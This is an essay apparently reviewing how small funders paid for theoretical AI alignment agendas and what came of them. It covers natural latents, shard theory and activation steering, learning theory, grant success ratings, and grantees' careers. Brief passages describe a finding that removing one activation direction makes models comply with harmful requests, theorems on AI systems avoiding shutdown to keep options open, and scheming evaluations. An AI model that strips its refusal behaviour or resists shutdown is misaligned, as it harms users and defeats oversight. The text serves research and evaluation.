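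Regrantors used the money in different ways. Ryan Kidd made 38 of the 146 grants, none larger than $20,000. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, with no other regrantor involved. He also gave $32,000 to fund one person's three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering. Gavin Leech put $97,000 into developing a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI, a project that many grant committees would probably have found too strange.

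But regrantors often chose the same projects. The eight largest projects received about $1.1 million, more than half the total, and at least two regrantors funded seven of them. Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave $200,000 of it after asking Forethought to apply. Since regrantors can read each other's public comments, we can't assume the five decided independently.

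Two of the projects were plainly theoretical. One, "Acausal research and interventions", concerns the idea that two agents with no contact might still coordinate, because each can work out how the other would reason. The team wants to keep AI systems from handling such situations badly. The project received $80,000 from three regrantors: $40,000 from Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, $30,000 from Lauren Mangla and $10,000 from Kidd. Larsen wrote that the team seemed to include some of the clearest thinkers on the subject, and that trusted people in the area had given "universally positive" references. LTFF managers used much the same evidence when they could not judge a theory themselves.

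The other project, "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models", received $40,000 from Larsen alone. Manifund's overview quotes regrantors' reasons only for the largest projects, so it does not include Larsen's reasons for this grant.

Letting individuals decide alone evidently did not make theory a priority. The two projects together received $120,000, or 6% of the cycle's money, close to the 5% that plainly conceptual work received from SFF in 2025. The share would be somewhat higher counting PIBBSS, which received $25,000 from Leech, and a $15,000 alignment residency that Richard Ngo supported.

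Letting one person make a grant alone made theory funding depend heavily on Larsen, who provided $80,000 of the $120,000 and made only five grants in the whole cycle. Mangla, who gave another $30,000, works at the same organisation. If Larsen had been too busy that year, the world-models project might have received nothing from Manifund, and the acausal project would have lost half its money.

Regrantors sometimes justified a grant on the grounds that other funders had neglected the project. Larsen and Mangla argued that Lightcone Infrastructure had trouble getting money from the usual sources. Nanda gave $60,000 to a fellowship for AI bloggers partly because it had "fallen through the cracks" of existing funding. Nanda took this as a sign that other funders had not rejected it for a good reason.

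*An Opinionated Review* argued that several of Manifund's most technically able regrantors, including Larsen and Ngo, made too few grants. It also objected that applicants were not clearly told that their proposals might never be evaluated by anyone with a budget. Manifund agreed that its regrantors were less active than it would like, and said that many of their grants had gone out in the last months of the year, as the programme ended. Someone who applied in spring might therefore have waited until autumn for a regrantor to start looking.

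## Which theoretical and unconventional agendas did they pay for, and what came of them?

The theoretical work that small funders paid for has led mostly to theorems and experiments on small models. None of the six agendas below has clearly become a safeguard in a deployed AI system. The most widely used result, a way to steer language models by editing their internal activity, came from a team whose theory of how AI systems acquire values has led to much less.

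Each amount in the table is the sum of the grants described below for that agenda, including money approved or pledged but not yet paid. It excludes grants to people who worked on related theories or later built on the results, and other support such as money from MIRI.

| Agenda | Grants | Theorems | Experiments on trained models | Influence on other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | $953,000 | Yes | Little so far | A small group, including critics |
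| Power-seeking, shard theory and steering | $607,000 | Yes, on power-seeking | Yes, on steering | Wide, for steering |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | About $340,000 | Yes | No | Small |
| Singular learning theory | $585,000 | Yes, but older than the grants | Yes, mostly on small models | Moderate |
| Ideas from other disciplines | $2.4 million | Not the main aim | Yes, on small models | Varied |
| Seldonian algorithms | $250,000 | Yes, but older than the grant | Yes, outside alignment | Little in alignment |

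### John Wentworth's natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds learning about the same world tend to summarise it with the same concepts. For example, a person and an AI would probably both find it useful to think about trees, even though there are countless other ways to group the leaves and branches in a forest. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes how this could help with alignment. Researchers would first learn enough about concepts and agency to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then look for a concept that makes a good target and redirect the AI's planning towards it.

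In its May 2021 report, the Long-Term Future Fund announced a $35,000 grant to Wentworth to develop tools for testing the hypothesis. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score and one did not score it. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated it, particularly liked an essay in which Wentworth argued that AI systems might learn human concepts without any special effort, and so turn out aligned "by default". Hubinger did not expect the project to change his mind much about how likely that was, but he thought the work would help people understand how models work internally. He also thought that researchers who had done good work deserved "a sort of tenure" to follow their own ideas. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI were also very positive about Wentworth.

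The later grants were much larger. After passing a $50,000 grant for general research to a private donor in late 2021, the LTFF gave Wentworth $180,000 in September 2022 and $200,000 in January 2024, each for a year. According to Zhang and colleagues, he planned to use the 2024 grant to build products and learn from user feedback whether the theory worked in practice. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for Wentworth and $230,000 for his collaborator David Lorell.

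### The natural latents theorem

The main result so far concerns what Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents. A latent is something that an agent uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. For example, if a gas has settled to an even temperature, you can work out that temperature from either of two distant parts of the gas. Once you know it, knowing the exact state of the particles in one part doesn't help you predict the state of those in the other. Temperature is therefore a natural latent, and any other full explanation of what the two parts have in common must contain enough information to work it out.

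Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state this formally. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two observations and Λ the latent. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), so the observations are independent once we know Λ.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, so either observation is enough to determine Λ.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of Bob's, as long as Bob's satisfies mediation.

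The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Alice's latent, so they are always equal to each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

Without further assumptions about Bob, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since either trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to cover every choice Bob could make, Alice's latent must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

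Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so it matters that the theorem tolerates small errors. With two observations, the errors simply add up:

H(Λ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂

The left side is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Alice's latent once we know Bob's latent Λᴮ. On the right, ε₀ is the information X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λᴮ, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent when we see only X₁ or only X₂, respectively.

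In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then does the same again. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two medians agree about 98% of the time. The median is therefore nearly redundant between the two batches, and anyone who knows the coin's bias can nearly always predict the median.

The theorem allows that Bob might be able to calculate Alice's concept without having anything like it himself, because his latent could just be raw data. A list of every particle's speed determines the temperature of a gas, but someone who has only the list may never think of temperature. The calculation could also be very difficult. To find a concept inside an AI, researchers would need to know that the AI represents it in a usable form, which the theorem does not guarantee.

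Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ satisfy some fixed constraint and are otherwise independent. Temperature fits this description well, but it is an open question whether honesty or human values do. The theorem does not show that trained networks learn natural latents, either. Wentworth and Lorell point to other evidence that minds and models converge, such as babies learning a word from a handful of examples and engineers successfully merging parts of different neural networks.

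### A failed proof and its replacement

Some promising latents remain partly random even given the observations. For instance, a die's bias explains why many rolls resemble each other, but no finite number of rolls reveals it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents stochastic. The guarantees for them are messier, and in a post introducing *Natural Latents*, they called an earlier paper based on stochastic latents "mediocre". They then thought they had proved that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever an approximate stochastic one does. This would have let them use the cleaner deterministic theory without losing generality, but the proof had a fatal flaw.

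Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake. The LTFF had given Gillen $40,000 in 2022 and Harwood $11,000 in 2023, though for different research. It had also helped to support one of the people who made the mistake.

In August 2026 Lorell (2026), in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, announced a new proof, after about a month of experiments with AI models. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It shows that for any two observations X and Y with finitely many possible values, and any latent V, there is a function Γ of the observations such that

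I(X;Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y | V) + I(V;X | Y) + I(V;Y | X)]

where I measures how much two variables reveal about each other. Each side adds up the amounts by which a latent falls short of mediation and redundancy. The constant C is the same for every case, so a good stochastic latent always has a deterministic counterpart that is at most C times worse.

The failed proof had a constant of 9, and the new one began with 1,771. Readers, who also used AI models, soon reduced it to 96 and showed that it cannot be lower than about 1.95. The size matters a lot in practice because the constant multiplies the stochastic latent's errors to give the limit on the deterministic errors. If the stochastic latent's errors add up to 0.03 bits, a constant of 1,771 gives a limit of 53 bits, which is too high to be useful. A constant of 96 lowers the limit to 2.9 bits, still more than the information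 in two coin flips, while a constant of 2 would give a useful limit of 0.06 bits.

One reader hoped for a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent would be at least as good at mediation as the stochastic one. Another posted a counterexample from the AI model Claude Opus 5. In it, X is a fair coin flip and Y is a noisy copy of X. A stochastic latent can reveal X one time in a hundred and otherwise reveal nothing, which improves mediation slightly and reduces redundancy very little. A deterministic latent cannot reveal X only sometimes, so improving mediation at all reduces redundancy by at least a hundred times as much.

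The new theorem strengthens the foundations but does not provide a method for reading an AI's concepts. The reader who had wanted the stronger version had put a lot of computing effort into the problem, but did not think it was particularly important to the wider agenda.

### Critics of natural abstractions

Before the natural latents paper, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan examined Wentworth's whole agenda in *Natural Abstractions*. They wrote out formal proofs of several of his results, then criticised his progress, his research methods and the agenda's relevance to alignment. Wentworth agreed that some key claims lacked theoretical support and that he had stated at least one of them too strongly. Chan later became a guest manager at the LTFF and was in that role when it gave Wentworth $200,000.

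Critics also complained that one of the early theorems needed infinitely many variables, which made it of little use for explaining a concept like "window", since the world has a limited number of windows. The theorem about natural latents avoids this problem because it works with only two observations and allows for error.

Another criticism came out of a fellowship that the LTFF itself had funded. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues, much as an earlier post did, that useful concepts depend on the observer. An animal that navigates by smell may divide up a forest very differently from a person. A supporter could reply that the natural latents theorem covers only agents who make the same predictions about the same observations. It would still be unclear whether a future AI, with different senses and goals, would share enough observations with us for the theorem to apply.

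The agenda remains small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on it. It also lists related theories by other people, some supported by the same funders. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is about how to store information so that answering a question about one part of the world requires looking up only a small part of the store. SFF recommended $593,000 for Eisenstat's research programme in 2025. Matthias Georg Mayer and Magdalena Wache, who co-authored a different theory, factored space models, had received LTFF stipends of $24,000 and $62,040 respectively in 2022.

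### From power-seeking theorems to steering

Oliver Habryka disagreed with most of Alexander Turner's research directions, yet ranked the LTFF's grants to Turner among its best in recent years. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists grants to Turner of $30,000 in 2020 for research on when AI systems seek power, $30,000 in 2021 for research on avoiding side effects, and $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a fellowship. In 2023 the fund gave $115,411 to a team of five led by Turner. It also approved $220,000 for another year of his research, but had not yet paid it when the report came out.

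Turner's early theorems formalized an old argument that AI systems with very different goals would all try to keep their options open. A simple example is a machine that can go left, to one possible final outcome, or right, to three. If we assign each outcome a random value, the best one is on the right three times out of four. Being switched off is like going left, because it usually leaves only one outcome. Turner and his colleagues proved more general versions of this result, in which the best behaviour for most goals keeps more options available.

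The theorems describe perfectly optimal behaviour for goals chosen more or less at random. Trained systems don't have randomly chosen goals and rarely behave optimally, so we can't infer from the theorems how likely a real AI system is to seek power. Habryka still thought the work was worth doing, but he deeply regretted its very academic presentation, which had led people to overestimate what the work showed. He said Turner seemed to regret this too.

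Turner next worked on shard theory, an informal account of how training shapes values. In this theory, a reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to the rewarded action, rather than simply becoming the system's goal. The system gradually builds up many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each active in particular situations. For example, a child who often gets sweets at a grandparent's house might develop a fondness for sweets and a separate fondness for the grandparent. In the autumn of 2022, the LTFF also gave $40,000 to Logan Smith and $100,000 to David Udell for related work.

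The theory itself has yielded little. There is no agreed mathematical definition of a shard, and nobody has used the theory to predict in detail which values a large model will acquire. Its supporters' best evidence comes from a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When Turner's team moved it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, as though it had two goals, each active in different situations. The team found eleven parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly control where the network went by changing them.

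They then applied a similar idea to language models, in a method called activation addition. To make GPT-2-XL, an older language model, write more lovingly, a researcher runs it once on the word "Love" and once on "Hate", and records its internal activity at the same layer each time. The difference between the two recordings is a steering vector. The researcher then gives the model a new prompt and adds a multiple of that vector to its activity:

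h′ = h + c × (h_love − h_hate)

Here h is the normal activity and c sets the strength. The model needs no further training.

Many researchers now use steering vectors, whether or not they are interested in shard theory. In April 2024, for example, the LTFF gave Oscar Balcells $40,356 to study how chat models refuse requests. Balcells and colleagues found that refusal in many models depends largely on a single direction in their internal activity. Removing that direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

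The fund was less successful in bringing this research to universities. It gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to rewrite the maze and steering results for academic readers, with help from outside writers. They produced two preprints, but as of the fund's next report, Zhang did not think a conference or journal had published either. Fund managers also worried that better steering might make AI systems more profitable and so speed up their development. Zhang guessed that making the grant had been the right decision.

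Habryka continued to fund Turner because Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach he thought fruitless. That reason holds whether or not shard theory is correct. Habryka considered it more important to reward work that proved him partly wrong than work whose effects he already felt sure about.

### Sparse autoencoders

Logan Smith's most useful results were also not in the original plan. The LTFF paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, at first for language-model tools to help alignment researchers and then for shard theory. By 2023 Smith was working with Hoagy Cunningham and others on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Ideally, each item represents something a person can recognise, such as a place or a tone of voice.

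Zhang considered the work on sparse autoencoders by independent researchers and Anthropic some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior technical researcher who read a draft of the fund's report strongly disagreed about the independent work. Both groups had published at around the same time, but this researcher thought only Anthropic's evidence was strong enough for others to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but not fully convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it.

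In 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public use Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature inside the model that represented the bridge, then strengthened it. This was a demonstration rather than a safeguard. It came from Anthropic's own research, and the company would very probably have made it without the LTFF's grants.

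By early 2024 the LTFF was applying a stricter standard to proposals for studying the inner workings of neural networks, because it thought other funders and employers were now supporting that work more. It partly credited its own grantees for this increased support.

### Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy wants to define the alignment problem mathematically and prove that certain systems solve it, as learning theory has done for simpler machine learning. The LTFF's $100,000 grant in April 2023 covered half of her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half. The fund had made a similar grant in late 2020. In 2025 SFF recommended $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which Kosoy leads.

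A typical theorem in this field limits an agent's regret, the difference between what it achieves and what it could have achieved if it had known its environment from the start. Most such theorems assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. This is unrealistic for a real-world agent, because the world contains the agent and is far too complicated for it to imagine in full.

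Kosoy's answer, developed with Alexander Appel, is called infra-Bayesianism. A hypothesis no longer has to assign a probability to everything. It can be a whole set K of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy π with the best worst case:

maximise over π the minimum over P in K of E_P[U(π)]

where U is the value of the outcome. Suppose an agent sees a long string of digits and notices that every second digit is zero, while the others follow no pattern it can understand. An ordinary Bayesian agent must still give probabilities for the confusing digits. An infra-Bayesian agent can adopt the hypothesis "every second digit is zero, and the others could be anything". If one bet pays $4 when the next predictable digit is zero, and another pays $10 when the next confusing digit is one, the agent takes the $4, because the other bet could pay nothing.

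Kosoy and Appel have proved regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents, but the agenda has no experiments on modern AI models. One objection is that an agent that always prepares for the worst case may be far too cautious. Supporters can reply that the worst case covers only what the agent has not learned, so its caution should shrink as it finds more patterns. A deeper problem is that nobody trains current AI systems in a way that guarantees they will choose like an infra-Bayesian agent. Kosoy's approach would help most if developers eventually built systems around such guarantees.

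Habryka expected the research to help mainly by exposing confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, though he had little confidence in this prediction. The work is so difficult to read that few people can check whether it has done so. Habryka had heard that an interview with Kosoy on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about alignment research, was a better introduction than the earlier writing. The LTFF also funded that podcast, and in 2022 it gave Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 to learn infra-Bayesianism before a training programme.

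### Singular learning theory

The LTFF first funded work on singular learning theory in February 2023, when it paid Liam Carroll $8,000 to spend six weeks explaining the theory to computer scientists in a series of blog posts. It later gave Zachary Furman $40,000 for six months in Daniel Murfet's research group at the University of Melbourne, Garrett Baker $17,500 to study how values develop in machine learning systems, and Timaeus $100,000 towards salaries. Timaeus had already received $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors. SFF recommended another $276,000 for Timaeus in 2025, but $206,000 of that was a matching pledge.

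The theory is a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed long before these grants. Statisticians traditionally measure a model's complexity by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That works badly for neural networks because many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. Watanabe replaced the count with a learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly the set of good settings shrinks as we lower the error we allow.

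If a model has one parameter, w, and its error is w², then w must be within 0.01 of zero to keep the error below one in 10,000. With an error of w⁴, w only has to be within 0.1. The w⁴ curve is flatter near zero, so more values of w give a low error. That gives it a smaller λ, 1/4 instead of 1/2, and it counts as simpler.

With n training examples, Bayesian learning tends to favour the kind of solution with the lowest value of

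n × L + λ × log n

where L is the average error. Say a crude solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while an accurate one has an error of 0.09 and a λ of 50. The formula favours the crude solution until there are about 49,000 examples, and then switches to the accurate one. Timaeus hopes to detect similar changes while a model is being trained, including any in which it acquires a dangerous ability or goal.

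Researchers at Timaeus and in Melbourne have estimated λ throughout the training of small language models. They used changes in λ to help divide training into stages, including one in which a model learns to continue patterns from earlier in the same text. Carroll co-wrote that study. Furman helped test the estimates on large but simplified networks for which mathematicians can calculate the true λ, and found them accurate.

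Critics point out that Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning with a great deal of data, whereas engineers train networks by making many small adjustments to reduce the error, so a formula for the first process may not describe the second. Researchers in the field usually reply that λ is still useful to measure, even if the theorems do not strictly apply. The experiments on small models support that reply, but they do not show that a change in λ would reveal a harmful goal, because a model can acquire harmless abilities as suddenly as harmful ones.

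### Ideas from other disciplines

The largest sums in this section went to organisations that bring other sciences into alignment research. At the end of 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $305,000 for the first PIBBSS fellowship, a summer programme that paired researchers from fields such as evolutionary biology with mentors in AI safety. Hubinger supported it mainly because so many good mentors wanted to join. He worried that the fellows, who might know little about AI safety, would leave the field afterwards, but thought the fund would at least find out how many stayed.

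LTFF made three more grants: $180,200 in June 2022 for extra fellows and a residency, $100,000 in March 2023 for six more fellows, and $103,822 in March 2024. SFF's $1,014,000 in 2025 was almost entirely a matching pledge. SFF also recommended $706,000 that year, including a $306,000 matching pledge, for ACS Research, a group in Prague that studies AI systems, people and institutions as parts of larger complex systems.

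The neuroscientist Adam Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers produced one strong result at PIBBSS, working with colleagues after an initial grant from Lightspeed. They used a theory from physics about what an ideal predictor must keep track of. Suppose a hidden machine has three states and produces symbols according to its current state. An observer who sees only the symbols can do no better than keep a probability for each state. We can draw each set of three probabilities as a point in a triangle, and for some machines the possible points form a fractal.

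The team trained a small language model to predict the symbols from such a machine, without giving it any information about the states. They found the same fractal inside the model, using only a simple linear map from its internal activity. So the model had learned to represent its uncertainty about the hidden states. This was a clear experimental test of a theoretical prediction, which conceptual research often lacks. But the model and its data were artificial, and the team knew the right answer in advance. Researchers who study a large model trained on ordinary text have no known answer to check their findings against.

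In early 2025 Jan Kulveit, who leads ACS Research, and several co-authors argued that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling, a process they called gradual disempowerment. If AI systems gradually take over work, culture and government, companies and states would depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. The co-authors included Nora Ammann, a founder of PIBBSS, and David Krueger, whose lab the LTFF had funded in 2021.

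The paper presents an argument, with no theorem or experiment. Some critics reply that if everyone had an AI system that truly served their interests, these systems would warn them in time and help them resist. The authors answer that anyone who acted on such a warning could lose out to competitors, much as a firm that refuses to automate may lose its customers. The idea has spread well beyond research and is the subject of the feature film that Gavin Leech supported through Manifund. SFF made its 2025 grant after the paper came out, so it was rewarding influence the group already had.

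### Seldonian algorithms

In late 2021 the LTFF also gave $250,000, more than any of its grants to Wentworth, for a software library based on the work of Philip Thomas, a computer science professor. Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, let a user set a limit on how often the algorithm may return a harmful model:

P(g(θ) > 0) ≤ δ

Here θ is the model that the algorithm returns, and g is positive when that model breaks the user's rule. A bank might require that a lending model's approval rates for two groups differ by no more than five percentage points, with at most a 5% chance of failure. The algorithm uses part of the data to find a model and the rest to test whether it can be confident enough that the model meets the requirement. If the model fails this test, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

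Hubinger, who also evaluated this grant, liked the framework because it made safety central to algorithm design, but he was less excited about the existing algorithms. His biggest worry was that Thomas had very little experience hiring and managing engineers. Hubinger and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which received the money, gave Thomas some help with this.

Thomas and his colleagues released a toolkit that other people can use, as promised, but it has had little visible influence on alignment research. Its guarantee holds only if the model's future cases resemble the data and someone can write down in advance what counts as harm. A bank can often meet both requirements, but the developers of a very capable AI system usually can't, because the system will face situations nobody has tested and could cause harm in ways nobody has thought to measure.

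## How often did the bets pay off?

The agendas described above are among the best-known work that small funders paid for, so they are a poor guide to how a typical grant turned out. The one systematic review covers 23 early LTFF grants. About half did as well as expected or better, and a quarter had too little public information to judge. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for the LTFF's later grants, or for grants from SFF or Manifund.

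### A review of 23 grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere reviewed the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Most of the grants came from the second round, in which the fund awarded $875,150 to 21 grantees (EA Funds, *April 2019*, 2019). Ozzie Gooen, who was briefly a guest manager at the fund in 2021, suggested the review to Sempere.

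Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and contacted few people directly, aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

| Rating | Grants | Total | Mean grant |
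|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
| All | 23 | $803,650 | $34,941 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. If all six grants with unknown outcomes succeeded too, the figure would be 74%. Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is closer to the 41% of the money that went to successful grants. The grants he could find the least information about were the largest on average.

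At first Sempere was inclined to treat silence as a sign of failure. He changed his mind after following up on some grants and finding that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or difficult for an outsider to appreciate. This matters especially for conceptual research, since a theorist may spend a year on private notes and conversations.

Sempere published only two of his ratings. One was for a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but thought its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider change in society, which is much harder to measure than views.

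The other grant gave Vyacheslav Matyuhin $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Matyuhin told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre running until 2020, after which it covered its own costs and moved online, with 100 to 120 registrations a week. He had felt somewhat burnt out but was becoming more optimistic. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, though he relied mainly on Matyuhin's account and could not read the centre's Russian website.

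Grantees rarely write publicly about grants that went badly. MIRI was open about its lack of progress, but it had millions of dollars in reserve, while someone who will need another stipend in six months has good reason to keep quiet. Sempere kept his other 21 ratings private, partly because a bad review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and partly because some of his judgments might be wrong. He showed them to some of the fund's managers, but donors can't check them.

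### Objections to the ratings

Readers asked whose expectations Sempere meant. A grant can beat the expectations of an outsider who reads a short description two years later and still disappoint the manager who approved it. The ratings also don't show how much benefit each grant produced. As one reader pointed out, the table would look the same if a single grant had produced 99% of the benefit. Without similar figures for another funder, donors could not tell whether the LTFF had done well.

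Another reader found the results reassuring. Of the 17 grants with a clear rating, six did better than expected, five did about as well and six did worse. This even split is roughly what we should see if the expectations were realistic. It doesn't show that the grants were worth their cost, because a fund could correctly expect very little from its grantees.

Sempere also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to perform much better. If that is right, the fund could have raised its success rate by funding only people who had already proved themselves in unpaid work, but it would have excluded anyone who couldn't afford to work unpaid. He thought individuals with a well-defined research plan had also done better, but warned that he might be judging plans as vague because they had failed.

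The sample is small and old. In a single later year, the fund made more than eleven times as many grants, with mostly different managers and less discussion of each grant.

### Later evaluations

In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, recommended the LTFF because it had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and room to use more money. Giving What We Can also criticised the fund's slow replies and thin records of its reasoning. The published findings do not include a count of successful and unsuccessful grants. Each evaluation took about ten researcher-days, including planning and correspondence. At the time, Giving What We Can and EA Funds were projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

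It is hard to count how many grants paid off. In a companion evaluation of a similar fund, *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) writes that experts on catastrophic risks often disagree about whether a grant's effect is positive or negative. A charity that hands out malaria nets can count the nets and estimate the deaths they prevent, but work on catastrophic risks has no widely accepted measures of success, and its effects are hard to trace to particular projects.

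Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, complained that EA Funds reported its grants but not their results, and then looked up some of the results. The post's full title mentions a $100,000 grant for a video game. Because the post highlights surprising cases, it is weak evidence about the average grant. A commenter from Lightcone Infrastructure replied that donors should not expect the rigour of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, because nobody can offer it for work on the long-term future. The commenter had wasted years of engineering time on failed projects but thought the successes had more than made up for them.

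That is a good reason for not giving precise estimates, but a weaker one for not publishing basic outcomes, such as whether the grantee finished the project and what they did next. The fund already had some of this information from grantees' reports.

Managers sometimes looked back at individual grants. In 2022 Linchuan Zhang recommended $200,000 for three programmers to build Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Zhang was unsure about the grant at first but later felt very good about it. By June 2023 he was more confused, according to notes published by Bergal and colleagues. The team was still doing well, but money had become scarce after FTX collapsed, so $200,000 seemed like much more to spend.

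Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* names seven grantees that stood out as "great": Manifold Markets, the alignment podcast AXRP, Robert Miles, a forecasting tournament on existential risks, David Krueger, Vanessa Kosoy and the training programme MATS. Kosoy is the only one whose grant paid mainly for conceptual research. The list is informed, but Bergal chaired the fund and named only its best results.

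When the LTFF closed in 2026, EA Funds called it highly impactful and said it had given many great organisations, projects and people their first cheque. Another EA Funds announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, attributed the fund's record mostly to particular people's judgement. Neither announcement reviewed how the roughly 820 grants turned out.

### Three careers

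Marius Hobbhahn is probably the fund's most impressive individual success. In July 2022 it gave him $30,103 for nine months of independent research alongside his doctorate in Tübingen. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists the outcomes as several papers and the founding of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. The same team of grantmakers made the grant and wrote the list.

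According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo now works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to evaluate models before release, and its results appear in the published safety documents for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, among others. It also makes software that monitors AI coding agents.

The stipend was only part of the help Hobbhahn received. He also lists a place in MATS, where he studied deceptive alignment (the possibility that a model behaves well in training only to protect other goals). The LTFF gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022, but the programme had other funders. Hobbhahn had already published research on the Alignment Forum and belonged to a highly selective German scholarship foundation, so he might well have started Apollo without the stipend.

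Even a small influence on Apollo's founding could have justified the stipend's cost. If a donor would have paid $5 million to bring Apollo into existence, the stipend needed to raise the chance of that happening by only 0.6 percentage points to be worth the money. We can't tell whether it raised the chance by that much, by far more, or not at all.

The LTFF also supported Richard Ngo's doctorate, on analogies between humans and very capable AI. EA Funds argued in *November 2020* (2020) that these analogies underlie many researchers' beliefs about future AI systems, and that clarifying them would probably bring major benefits. Those benefits are hard to check, since people seldom record which argument clarified their thinking. Ngo now makes grants through Manifund. His largest in the 2025 cycle was $100,000 for Apart Research, which he praised for "building a culture of hands-on experimentation".

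The Long-Term Future Fund granted David Krueger up to $200,000 to help a whole laboratory at Cambridge. The fund expected SFF to want to support Krueger too, so it arranged to receive the first $120,000 of any SFF money for him. This could reduce its net cost to as little as $80,000. In the fund's report, Adam Gleave estimated that graduates of a laboratory focused on safety would save six months to a year of reading and clarifying their ideas. He also hoped the laboratory would attract researchers who had no connection with effective altruism.

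Krueger is now a professor at the University of Montreal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes him as saying that, until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Safety research has since gained ground in universities, as Gleave hoped. But powerful AI has also become a mainstream concern, which would have happened without a new laboratory at Cambridge. The fairest test of the grant would be to compare what Krueger's students went on to do with what similar students did elsewhere.

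Like Hobbhahn and Ngo, Joel Becker is a former grantee who now gives money away. He received $42,000 from the LTFF in 2021 for research on forecasting and pandemics during an economics doctorate, and is another Manifund regrantor. These careers are successful but are weak evidence that the fund chose well. Someone can become a grantmaker because they are good at research or because other grantmakers know them, and the LTFF was more likely to fund applicants its managers already knew.

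The clearest practical successes usually came after people moved from theory towards experiments. Deceptive alignment began as a conceptual argument, and Hobbhahn's company now tests for related behaviour. Alexander Turner went from theorems about power-seeking to steering language models. Kosoy and John Wentworth have stayed with theory, and their results are the hardest to assess. Theory may prepare people to choose good experiments, or experiments may simply produce results that others can recognise, and these few careers fit both explanations.

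### Who deserves the credit?

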